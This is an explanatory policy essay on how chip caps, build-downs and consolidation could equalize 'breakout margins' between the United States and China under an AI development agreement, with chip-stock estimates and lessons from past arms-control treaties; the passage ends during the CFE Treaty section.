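# Unequal caps, chip reductions and consolidation as ways to equalize AI breakout margins

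## What a breakout margin is and what would make two of them equal

Researchers have proposed several international agreements under which states would stop or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Most of the proposals start with the United States and China, because most of the companies that build such systems operate there. As in arms control, one rival may sign an agreement, wait, and then rush to build what it promised not to build.

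The danger that rush poses to the others depends on how long the violator needs to finish and how long the others need to notice and stop it. A violator's speed depends heavily on how many specialized computer chips it has, and states have very different numbers of them. A state with more chips could break the agreement and reach a forbidden capability sooner than its rival could, so the agreement leaves the rival more exposed. The breakout margin measures that exposure in days.

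### Why agreements count chips

Building a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power ("compute"). Anyone who obtains the data or algorithms can copy them at almost no cost, which is not possible with the chips that provide compute.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues for checking compute. Frontier training runs use enormous amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The computers fill large buildings, which makes them easier to monitor than data or code. Governments can count them and block their sale. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

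An AI chip (or accelerator) is a processor specialized for training and running AI models, such as a GPU or a TPU. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. A state's chip stock is all the AI chips that it or its companies control, measured in H100e.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred counting chips to counting data centers, even though data centers are bigger and easier to photograph. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several modest data centers may come to do the work of one huge one. A secret data center may also escape notice, whereas every advanced chip comes out of a narrow supply chain that inspectors could watch from the start.

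Compute is usually compared to uranium. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call compute the part of AI development that most resembles uranium, but point out a difference. An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how far the operators have enriched the uranium, which shows whether they are making reactor fuel or bomb material. An inspector walking through a data center cannot tell by looking whether the chips were used last month to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, because computations leave no comparable physical trace. This is a reason to limit how many chips a state has as well as what it does with them.

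### Breakout time and the time to respond

Nuclear diplomacy also supplied the word "breakout." The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) describes its common usage as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb. The American negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wanted that time to be at least a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) cites two former officials on why. Jon Wolfsthal wrote that the year was meant to leave time for an international response. Robert Einhorn's test was that Iran must not have the equipment to break out faster than other countries could intervene. On this reasoning, the breakout time only had to be longer than the response would take.

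The same comparison works for AI. Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to break an agreement to its reaching the forbidden AI capability. Detection and response time is the time the other parties need to notice a violation and act on it. The breakout margin is the difference:

breakout margin = breakout time − detection and response time

If the margin is negative, the violator finishes before anyone can stop it.

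The closest formal treatment is the economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following country that have both paused AI development. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader keeps its lead only if the time to detect the violation plus the time for a response to take effect is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. This is the same condition as a positive breakout margin, except that in Gan's model the leader responds by restarting its own program, and nobody shuts down the violator's.

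Gan also treats detection as probabilistic, with inspectors uncovering a violation at some average rate per month. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and a 32 percent chance of being discovered in that time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. So monitoring that deters a calculating government may be much too weak for someone who thinks one successful breakout would be a catastrophe. A single figure for detection time, like the 60 days in the example below, leaves out the chance that a violation goes undetected until the breakout succeeds.

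### Two states, four sets of chip stocks

For a single large training run, breakout time follows from a division:

breakout time = training compute required ÷ (number of chips × effective computing speed per chip)

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A chip's "effective" speed is the speed it achieves in a real training run. This is well below the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips.

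The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any actual country. Suppose the forbidden capability takes a training run of 1e28 FLOP (a 1 followed by 28 zeros). That is 500 times the 2e25 FLOP that the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* gives for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Each H100e delivers 4e14 effective FLOP per second. State A has 10 million H100e and State B has 2 million. Each state needs 60 days to detect a violation by the other and respond.

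State A's chips together perform 4e21 FLOP per second, so they need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to perform 1e28 FLOP. State B has a fifth of the chips and needs 145 days. If each state takes 60 days to respond to the other's cheating, State B's response would come a month too late, while State A's would come with 85 days to spare.

Negotiators could try to close this gap by raising the smaller stock to match the larger (leveling up) or by cutting the larger to match the smaller (leveling down). They could also ask both sides for the same percentage cut.

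| Case (illustrative) | A's chips (H100e) | B's chips (H100e) | A's breakout time (days) | B's breakout time (days) | A's margin (days) | B's margin (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 million | 2 million | 29 | 145 | −31 | +85 |
| Leveling up | 10 million | 10 million | 29 | 29 | −31 | −31 |
| Leveling down | 2 million | 2 million | 145 | 145 | +85 | +85 |
| 90% cut by both | 1 million | 200,000 | 289 | 1,447 | +229 | +1,387 |

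Leveling up makes the margins exactly equal but worsens the situation, because both states can then finish before anyone stops them, whereas today only State A can. Leveling down also makes the margins equal, but leaves both positive. A negotiator who asks only for parity may therefore get the dangerous kind, in which both margins are negative.

The 90 percent cut keeps the ratio at five to one, since both stocks shrink by the same factor, but it widens the gap between the two breakout times from 116 days to 1,157. That looks very unfair to State B if fairness is measured in days, but State B is safer from a secret breakout by its rival than it would be with equal stocks of 2 million each. Both margins are positive, and even State A's is far longer than under leveling down (229 days against 85).

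In this example, a breakout time of 60 days corresponds to about 4.8 million H100e, so any state with fewer chips than that has a positive margin, whatever its rival holds. State A could therefore make its margin positive by giving up a little over half its chips, even if State B gave up none. A cut to just under 4.8 million H100e would leave almost no room for error. At 4 million, the margin would be 12 days.

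The other way to lengthen a margin is to respond faster. If State B could detect and answer a violation within 25 days, State A could keep all 10 million chips and still have a margin of four days. But faster detection has its own drawback. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that each increase in assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that better AI tools for analyzing inspection data make this worse because they also let inspectors infer more about everything besides compliance.

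Differences in detection can also make margins unequal when stocks are equal. Suppose both states have 2 million H100e, but State B is harder to inspect, so a violation there takes 120 days to detect and answer instead of 60. State A's margin is still +85 days, but State B's is only +25. To restore equality without better inspections, State B would have to reduce its stock to about 1.4 million. Equal chip stocks are therefore a reasonable proxy for equal margins only between states that are about equally transparent.

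### When equal margins matter and when positive ones are enough

Two margins are sufficient if both are positive, and equal if they are the same length. Whether an agreement needs sufficient or equal margins depends mostly on what the response to a breakout can do.

Suppose the other parties can stop a violator by cutting the power to its data centers, disabling its chips, or threatening consequences so severe that its government gives up. A violator that needed 289 days would then fail, and so would one that needed 1,447, so the margins only have to be sufficient. State B might resent the five-to-one ratio, but the ratio would not endanger it.

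Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes more bleakly that the great powers cannot halt each other's development and that they keep to the agreement mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. The only response to cheating is then to race, so it matters a great deal who is faster. A margin that is merely positive gives the slower state a warning but little ability to act on it.

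Open withdrawal can lead to the same outcome without any cheating. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice, and Finke recommends allowing it here in extraordinary circumstances, with a notice period of four months (about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date). Once the notice period ends, there is no violation to detect, and both sides may start on the same day. After the 90 percent cuts, State A would finish 1,157 days ahead of State B, compared with 116 days with today's stocks. The cuts would therefore give State B more protection against secret cheating but leave it in a much worse position if the agreement collapsed. I think this drawback would matter a great deal to defense planners, even though it would be easy to miss in the treaty's text.

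The 1,157 days overstate the problem, because the formula holds the number of chips fixed during the breakout, whereas a state would buy more hardware during a four-year training run. If each state immediately began adding chips fast enough to double its stock every six months (the growth rate Gan assumes for computing power), State A would finish in about 195 days and State B in about 493, a gap of some 300 days. With today's stocks, the same assumption gives a gap of 88 days, so the proportional cut still leaves State B more than three times as far behind when both states add chips.

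Equality also has a drawback in Gan's model. A follower that starts six months behind, with less compute than the leader, needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Much of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. A follower that starts equally far behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Giving the follower equal compute corresponds to leveling up, and the result agrees with the table.

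If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Whether they would accept monitoring then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is decisive, Gan finds no point at which both countries would accept the cost of enough monitoring. If a decisive lead takes twelve months, both would accept that cost for roughly the first year of the pause. Gan stresses that these results depend on assumed payoffs and costs. The general finding that countries accept monitoring more readily when a decisive lead takes longer deserves more trust than the specific dates.

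Even a large margin helps only if the other side is willing to use it. In Gan's model, the leader responds to a violation by restarting a race that may itself end in disaster. If that risk is high enough, the leader prefers to stay paused even after catching the follower. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat credible again. A positive margin therefore guarantees time to act, but chip counts do not determine whether anyone will.

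### What the formula omits

The formula covers only one training run on all of a state's chips. It leaves out some things that would slow a violator down, such as experiments, failed runs, and the compute needed to serve existing users or put the new model to work. If State A kept half its chips serving users, it would need 58 days instead of 29. Other omitted factors would speed a violator up. A state that already has strong models could build on them, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Algorithmic progress also lowers the compute that a given capability requires, which is why *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds must fall over time. If the requirement in the example dropped to a third, leveling down to 2 million chips each would leave both margins at −12 days. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse add that there is no mature science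 of predicting AI capabilities from compute, so all such estimates are less certain than their nuclear equivalents.

That last uncertainty affects where negotiators set the legal limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and proposes prohibiting training runs above 1e24 FLOP as a precaution. On paper, State A's chips would pass that limit in about four minutes. Passing it would be a violation but not yet a breakout, because breakout time runs until a state reaches the dangerous capability.

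### Caps, build-downs and consolidation

The proposals for narrowing the gap between two states fall into three families.

Caps limit how many chips a party may hold, buy or add. An asymmetric cap requires one party to give up more chips than another, or allows it fewer. Even a cap that removes no chips can help, because margins can shrink under an agreement that restricts only training, even if everyone complies. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although neither country has advanced its AI. Freezing the stocks would stop that decline, but it wouldn't help a state like A, whose margin is negative on the first day.

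Build-downs reduce existing stocks by retiring chips, destroying them, or letting them wear out without replacement. They can turn a negative margin positive. Deeper cuts make honest counting more important, because a hidden stock, meaning chips a party keeps outside its declared total, has a larger effect on breakout time. If State B hid 200,000 H100e on top of its current 2 million, its breakout time would fall from 145 days to 132. If it hid the same number after a 90 percent cut had reduced its declared stock to 200,000, its breakout time would fall from 1,447 days to 723.

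Consolidation moves chips from many sites into a few declared facilities, which are data centers that their owners report to the other parties and open to their monitoring. This can shorten the time the other parties need to detect and stop a violation, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips. Inspectors on site might notice a forbidden run within days, and if they also controlled the power supply or network connections, they might be able to end it. In the example, State A could keep all 10 million chips if the others could reliably detect and stop a violation in under 29 days. But the chips would still exist, and a host government that expelled the inspectors and kept the chips running would again be 29 days from finishing its training run.

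## Who holds the world's AI chips and how well they can be counted

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so every figure for a country's stock is an estimate. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, contains some of the most detailed estimates. Epoch AI uses company accounts, chip prices and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips each manufacturer has sold and who bought them.

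At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million. Five American hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers), Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, together owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. Google's self-designed chips account for almost 4 million H100e of its stock, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that interval, 1.4 million H100e, is more than Chinese companies officially own in total.

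Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026 and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the shares for 2024 at 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 10 percent for everyone else. The methods differ too much for these figures to show that China's share fell from 15 to 10 percent, although Epoch AI found that the share owned by Chinese companies had fallen over time.

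### Location, ownership and access

An AI chip can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a customer from a third. Oracle, an American company, has a data center on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The data center's chips count as Indonesian by location, American by ownership and probably Chinese by access.

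The table shows how each wider definition changes China's apparent breakout time around the start of 2026. It uses the same training run, chip speed and 60-day response time as the earlier example.

| Chips counted as China's | Stock (H100e) | Breakout time (days) | Margin (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.1 million | 263 | +203 |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million (1.4–2.7 million) | 161 (107–207) | +101 (+47 to +147) |
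| All of these plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 103 (60–161) | +43 (0 to +101) |

The top row shows ownership as Epoch AI records it. The next row adds 660,000 H100e, the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, so this row approximates how many chips are located there. Its total is about 9 percent of the world's, close to the customs figure. The bottom row shows access, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and overseas rentals.

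Widening the definition takes 160 days off China's breakout time without moving a single chip. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, the margin disappears.

Counting chips by owner or by location makes little difference for the American side. Seven American companies (the five hyperscalers, the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI) owned about 78 percent of the world's chips, or 15.6 million H100e, enough to finish the run in 19 days. If 72 percent of the world's chips were on American soil, those 14.4 million H100e would finish it in 20 days. The margin is about −40 days either way. Negotiations over which definition to use would therefore mostly concern China's stock.

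The best way to count a country's chips depends on the kind of breakout. In a secret breakout, a Chinese company could train on rented chips in Malaysia until somebody noticed, so it is better to count chips by who has access to them. In an open breakout, the chips' owner or the Malaysian government could cut the company off, while Beijing could commandeer every chip on its own territory, whoever owned it, so it is better to count by location. Ownership is a less suitable measure in both cases, but it is the best documented.

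The access figure is also the least stable. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rentals made up more than a third of China's compute. In November, using a new model, it put them at about a fifth, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. The November figures imply a Chinese total of around 6 million H100e, over twice the total estimated in April, and it is hard to tell how much of the increase is real growth and how much comes from the new model. The rentals may now shrink, since a US rule of November 2026 requires licenses for them. The visible part is easy to watch because three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

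All these breakout times assume that a state can pool chips that competing companies now hold. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that pooling American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. In a scenario by AI Futures Project, China gathers 10 percent of the world's compute in one national project while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent, so a five-to-one American lead in chips becomes a lead of two to one or less between the largest projects. But a breakout may not require pooling. Google's 5 million H100e would finish the example's training run in 58 days, just inside the 60-day response time, if the company used them for nothing else.

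### What concentrated ownership offers an inspector

According to Epoch AI, the five American hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. An inspector with access to these five companies' records could therefore account for most of the world's AI chips. The companies keep purchase orders, pay electricity bills and publish accounts that outside auditors already check.

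CoreWeave's public disclosures help outsiders estimate how many chips it has. In a filing for American investors, it reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI divided the power added that year by the GPUs added and got 1,472 watts per GPU, close to the 1,454 watts calculated independently from the hardware's specifications. For 2025 the company disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. From that and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave was running the equivalent of 781,000 H100s at the end of the year, with a 90 percent range of 758,000 to 805,000. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. To hide a large number of chips, a company like this would have to falsify its power use, purchases and revenue so that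 they still matched.

Large data centers also make chips easier to count. Epoch AI put the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, at about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, and xAI's two Colossus data centers near Memphis at 550,000 at the end of 2025. Each of those totals is about half of what Chinese companies officially owned. But Epoch AI's tracker of large data centers covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI Chip Owners*.

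Smaller owners hold much of the rest. Epoch AI could not assign about a quarter of Nvidia's compute to any named company. Much of that quarter probably belongs to neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and many are outside both the United States and China. Nvidia earned 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue from "sovereign AI" projects, which build up other countries' AI capacity, and named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main customers. A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would not give inspectors the right to enter sites in other countries.

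Chips at government and military sites are even harder to count, because the sites publish no accounts and their owners have good reasons to keep foreigners out. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites unnamed people who said the Chinese company Huawei had reserved about 100,000 of its best chips in 2025 for its own cloud unit and possibly some state-linked projects. Commercial sales records might miss such chips.

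Counting from records can also include the same chips twice. Meta rents chips from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents some from neoclouds and rents them out again. If each company declared all the compute it used, the total would be too high. Counting serial numbers at each site would avoid this.

The most serious limit is that all five hyperscalers are subject to American law. Their records would help Chinese inspectors check the American stock, provided the US government let the companies share them and did not order them to leave anything out. American inspectors would learn almost nothing about China's stock from those records. Epoch AI has not yet broken down Chinese buyers by company, so it groups them all in a single category. Public information is therefore better for the United States, which has the larger stock and would have to make the bigger cuts under leveling down, than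 for China, whose smaller total is more sensitive to a miscount.

### Building a baseline count

A baseline count would have four steps, each with its own errors: totaling the chips that factories have made, tracing them through sales and customs records, comparing the result with visible data centers, and sending inspectors to count chips on site.

**Factory output** sets an upper limit on how many chips can exist. The actual number is lower because chips break and owners retire them. Epoch AI uses a typical lifespan of three to six years. Factories produce dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, and a finished chip may contain one or several. Converting a factory's die count into a chip count therefore requires knowing which chips the dies went into.

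**Sales records** show who bought the chips, but most manufacturers publish revenue, not unit numbers. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales by dividing its revenue by estimated prices. In a rare disclosure that allows a check on this method, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The errors nearly cancel in units, but a Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the model underestimates total computing power by about 7 percent, or 850,000 H100e, which is about three-quarters of what Chinese companies officially owned.

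Converting to H100e adds another error, because the unit compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic and leaves out memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to comply with export rules, and these count as only 224,000 H100e. But ChinaTalk points out that the H20's large memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at running finished models. If a forbidden capability depended on running many copies of a model, a baseline in H100e would understate what those chips could do.

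**Customs records** track chips across borders and can reveal discrepancies in reported trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling, but it doesn't show where the servers went next.

**Satellite images and power use** can reveal a large data center that nobody has declared. Images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, which an analyst can use to estimate how much power a site could draw. They cannot show which chips are inside. An analyst who knew only that CoreWeave had 850 megawatts and assumed all its chips were H100s would count 577,000 H100e. That is about a quarter below Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more computing per watt. An analyst could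 also overcount, because a building may have power long before it has chips.

**Inspection** is the most direct check, and Nvidia has already tried something like it. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nvidia could tell from the count that the other 50,000 were missing from the sites it visited, but not where they were. They may have gone to China, though nobody has proved this.

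Estimates of smuggling are imprecise for the same reason. Indictments and press investigations cover about 300,000 H100e of allegedly diverted or missing chips. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and it used a range of 10 to 80 percent. A second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell, had a somewhat higher median and an even wider range.

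A baseline also needs a fixed date because the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world stock at the end of 2025. At that rate, Nvidia would add nearly 2 million H100e during each month of negotiation over the count. Some chips would be in warehouses or on their way to a data center on the day of the count. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025.

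### How much Huawei produces

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI collected estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend output from the US Commerce Department, the investment research firm Bernstein and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, then made its own. The H100e figures for the first three are their chip numbers converted at Epoch AI's rates.

| Source of the 2025 estimate | Ascend chips | H100e |
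|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | about 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 530,000 (450,000–620,000) |

Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Many of Huawei's Ascend chips contained foreign parts, and The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis's finding that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. Inspectors who counted only what left Chinese factories would have missed the chips made from that stockpile.

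The higher estimates also disagree on the mix of chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei is making 653,000 of its 910C, which contains two dies, and 152,000 of the older 910B, which contains one. That would take almost 1.5 million dies, but the unnamed people in the Gulf News report said Huawei would distribute at most 1 million dies in 2025. The Japan Times reported a plan for 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, roughly half of SemiAnalysis's 910C figure.

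Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. It based this estimate on Huawei's memory supplies, because shortages of high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor) limit production more than shortages of dies. Factory capacity would be a poor guide, since SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, could produce millions of them a month on fewer than half of its advanced production lines. But counting high-bandwidth memory would no longer be enough, because about half of the Ascends expected in 2026 are a model that probably uses ordinary memory. So inspectors would need records from memory makers, SMIC and the plants that assemble the finished chips.

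The Commerce Department's figure and Epoch AI's differ by around 400,000 H100e, about as much as Nvidia ships in a week. An error of that size would hardly matter in the American count, but in the Chinese count, adopting the lower figure would cut the official stock from 1.1 million H100e to about 700,000 and raise the apparent breakout time from 263 days to more than 400. If the agreement used the lower figure and the higher one were correct, China could keep the difference as a hidden stock, which would matter most after deep cuts. If the agreement used the higher figure and the lower one were correct, American inspectors would accuse China of hiding chips that never existed.

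Inspectors could settle part of this by counting the Ascends that Huawei and its customers are willing to show them. That would establish a minimum, but the two governments would still have to agree on an allowance for chips the inspectors hadn't seen. An equal allowance would affect China's breakout time more. In the example, adding 500,000 H100e to each side would shorten the American breakout time from 19 days to 18 and China's from 263 days to 181.

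## Past treaties that cut one side more than the other

Leveling down to China's chip stock would require the United States to give up most of its chips and China to give up almost none. States have accepted terms this lopsided before. In 1922 the United States agreed to scrap more warships than anyone else, and Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its main rivals. The Soviet Union later destroyed more missiles than the United States and, with its allies, agreed to destroy more tanks than NATO. In 2015 Iran restricted its uranium enrichment, and none of the countries it negotiated with accepted a similar limit.

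### Battleships: the Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time). In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships totaling about 846,000 tons. He asked Britain to scrap about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000. Fifteen of the American ships were still under construction. These 15 made up almost three-quarters of the American tonnage to be scrapped, and the United States had already spent more than $330 million on them.

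The final treaty stayed close to this plan. It capped total capital ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The first three caps give the treaty's well-known 5:5:3 ratio. The US Navy stopped work on the battleship *Washington* two days after the signing, when the ship was about three-quarters finished, and sank it as a target in 1924.

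The United States had the industry to outbuild every other country, but Congress might never have paid to finish the ships that Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes traded away. Although President Harding wanted a strong navy, The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes considerable opposition in Congress, led by Senator William Borah, to continuing the wartime buildup.

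Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says Japanese moderates accepted limits because they feared an arms race would hurt the economy, and because the head of the delegation, Naval Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. A race against a much larger economy could easily have left Japan with less than 60 percent.

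In return, Katō also got the United States and Britain to agree not to build new fortifications at their bases in the western Pacific. The American ban covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, and Japan reluctantly accepted the same restriction on many of its own islands. Hughes thought the United States was giving up little, because Congress would not have funded big Pacific bases in peacetime anyway. The National Interest concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Some Americans saw this at the time. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, an April 1922 critique that Teaching American History reproduces, says the argument over the ratio concealed Japan's real objective.

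In the terms used for AI chips, Japan accepted a smaller stock of ships in exchange for more time. Without forward bases, the American fleet would have needed longer to arrive in strength, so Japan faced less danger than the 5:3 ratio in ships suggested.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. It prescribed how to destroy a ship and by when, and it required governments to notify each other when they began building a replacement. That was enough to verify the number of battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés can watch. A ship's weight was harder to verify because nobody can measure it from the shore, and Japan later built heavy cruisers that exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons per ship. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, so the powers began racing to build them and had to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930.

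A group of Japanese naval officers called the Fleet Faction resented the ratio and wanted parity. As they gained influence, Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Talks on a replacement had failed early that year. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were convinced they would win a new race. The Institute also quotes a cheerful Los Angeles Times editorial: "So now for a naval race!" The historian Stephen Pelz later wrote that the failure of the talks began the race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

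### Missiles: the INF Treaty, 1987

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 the NATO countries decided to seek a treaty limiting such missiles while preparing to deploy 572 American ones in Western Europe from 1983. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The new American missiles were not yet in Europe, so the Soviet Union would have had to destroy missiles it had already deployed, while the United States would only have had to cancel a planned deployment. Many peace activists thought Reagan had designed the offer to be rejected.

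The Soviet position changed after the deployments began. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, returned in 1985, and hinted at a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles while the American deployments continued. In 1986 the two sides agreed in principle to limit each country to 100 warheads on these missiles, with none in Europe. In July 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted a limit of zero. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

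The INF Treaty set equal limits but required unequal cuts. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, reports cuts of 1,846 missiles for the Soviet Union and 846 for the United States. The gap in warheads was wider because the Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. If all the other missiles carried one, the Soviet Union gave up the means to deliver about 3,150 warheads and the United States 846.

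But the Soviet Union also removed a threat to its own territory. The American missiles in West Germany could reach it, whereas the SS-20s could not reach the American mainland. This exchange probably mattered more to Soviet leaders than the totals. The timing suggests that NATO's deployments had an effect, but Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, also wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. The timing alone cannot establish which factor was decisive.

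Neither side could destroy a missile unless the other side's inspectors were present. Crews burned rocket motors, crushed their casings, cut up launchers and blew up missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed 72 of its SS-20s by launching them. The negotiators also worried about the balance during the three years of destruction. By the start of the 29th month, neither side could have more deployed launchers than it needed for missiles carrying 171 warheads, which meant 57 SS-20s for the Soviet Union and 171 single-warhead missiles for the United States. A chip agreement with unequal cuts would need a similar schedule, or one side could be dangerously exposed halfway through even if the end point were safe for both.

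Inspectors began by checking the declared stocks. In the first 60 days, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31 inspections. Each country could then station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's factories for as long as 13 years. The Americans watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and the Soviets watched a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

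Monitoring at Votkinsk was difficult because the plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was assembling the SS-25, a similar missile with a longer range that the treaty permitted. To tell them apart without opening every container, the United States built an X-ray scanner for railcars that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage. The scanner was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after monitoring began. Soviet officials then objected to its operating procedures, and in March they sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month. Harahan treats this dispute as the one major exception to a monitoring system that otherwise developed as its negotiators had intended.

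Both countries finished destroying the missiles on schedule in 1991. The treaty's inspection rights expired ten years later, but its ban on new missiles had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. The State Department raised the issue again in its annual compliance reports through 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied the charge, and no inspectors had the right to investigate it. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

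### Tanks: the CFE Treaty, 1990

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks on cutting their armies in central Europe in 1973. At the first meeting, Soviet negotiators objected to NATO's proposed name, Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, because "balanced" implied that the Warsaw Pact, which had more forces, should cut more. The talks lasted 16 years without producing a treaty.

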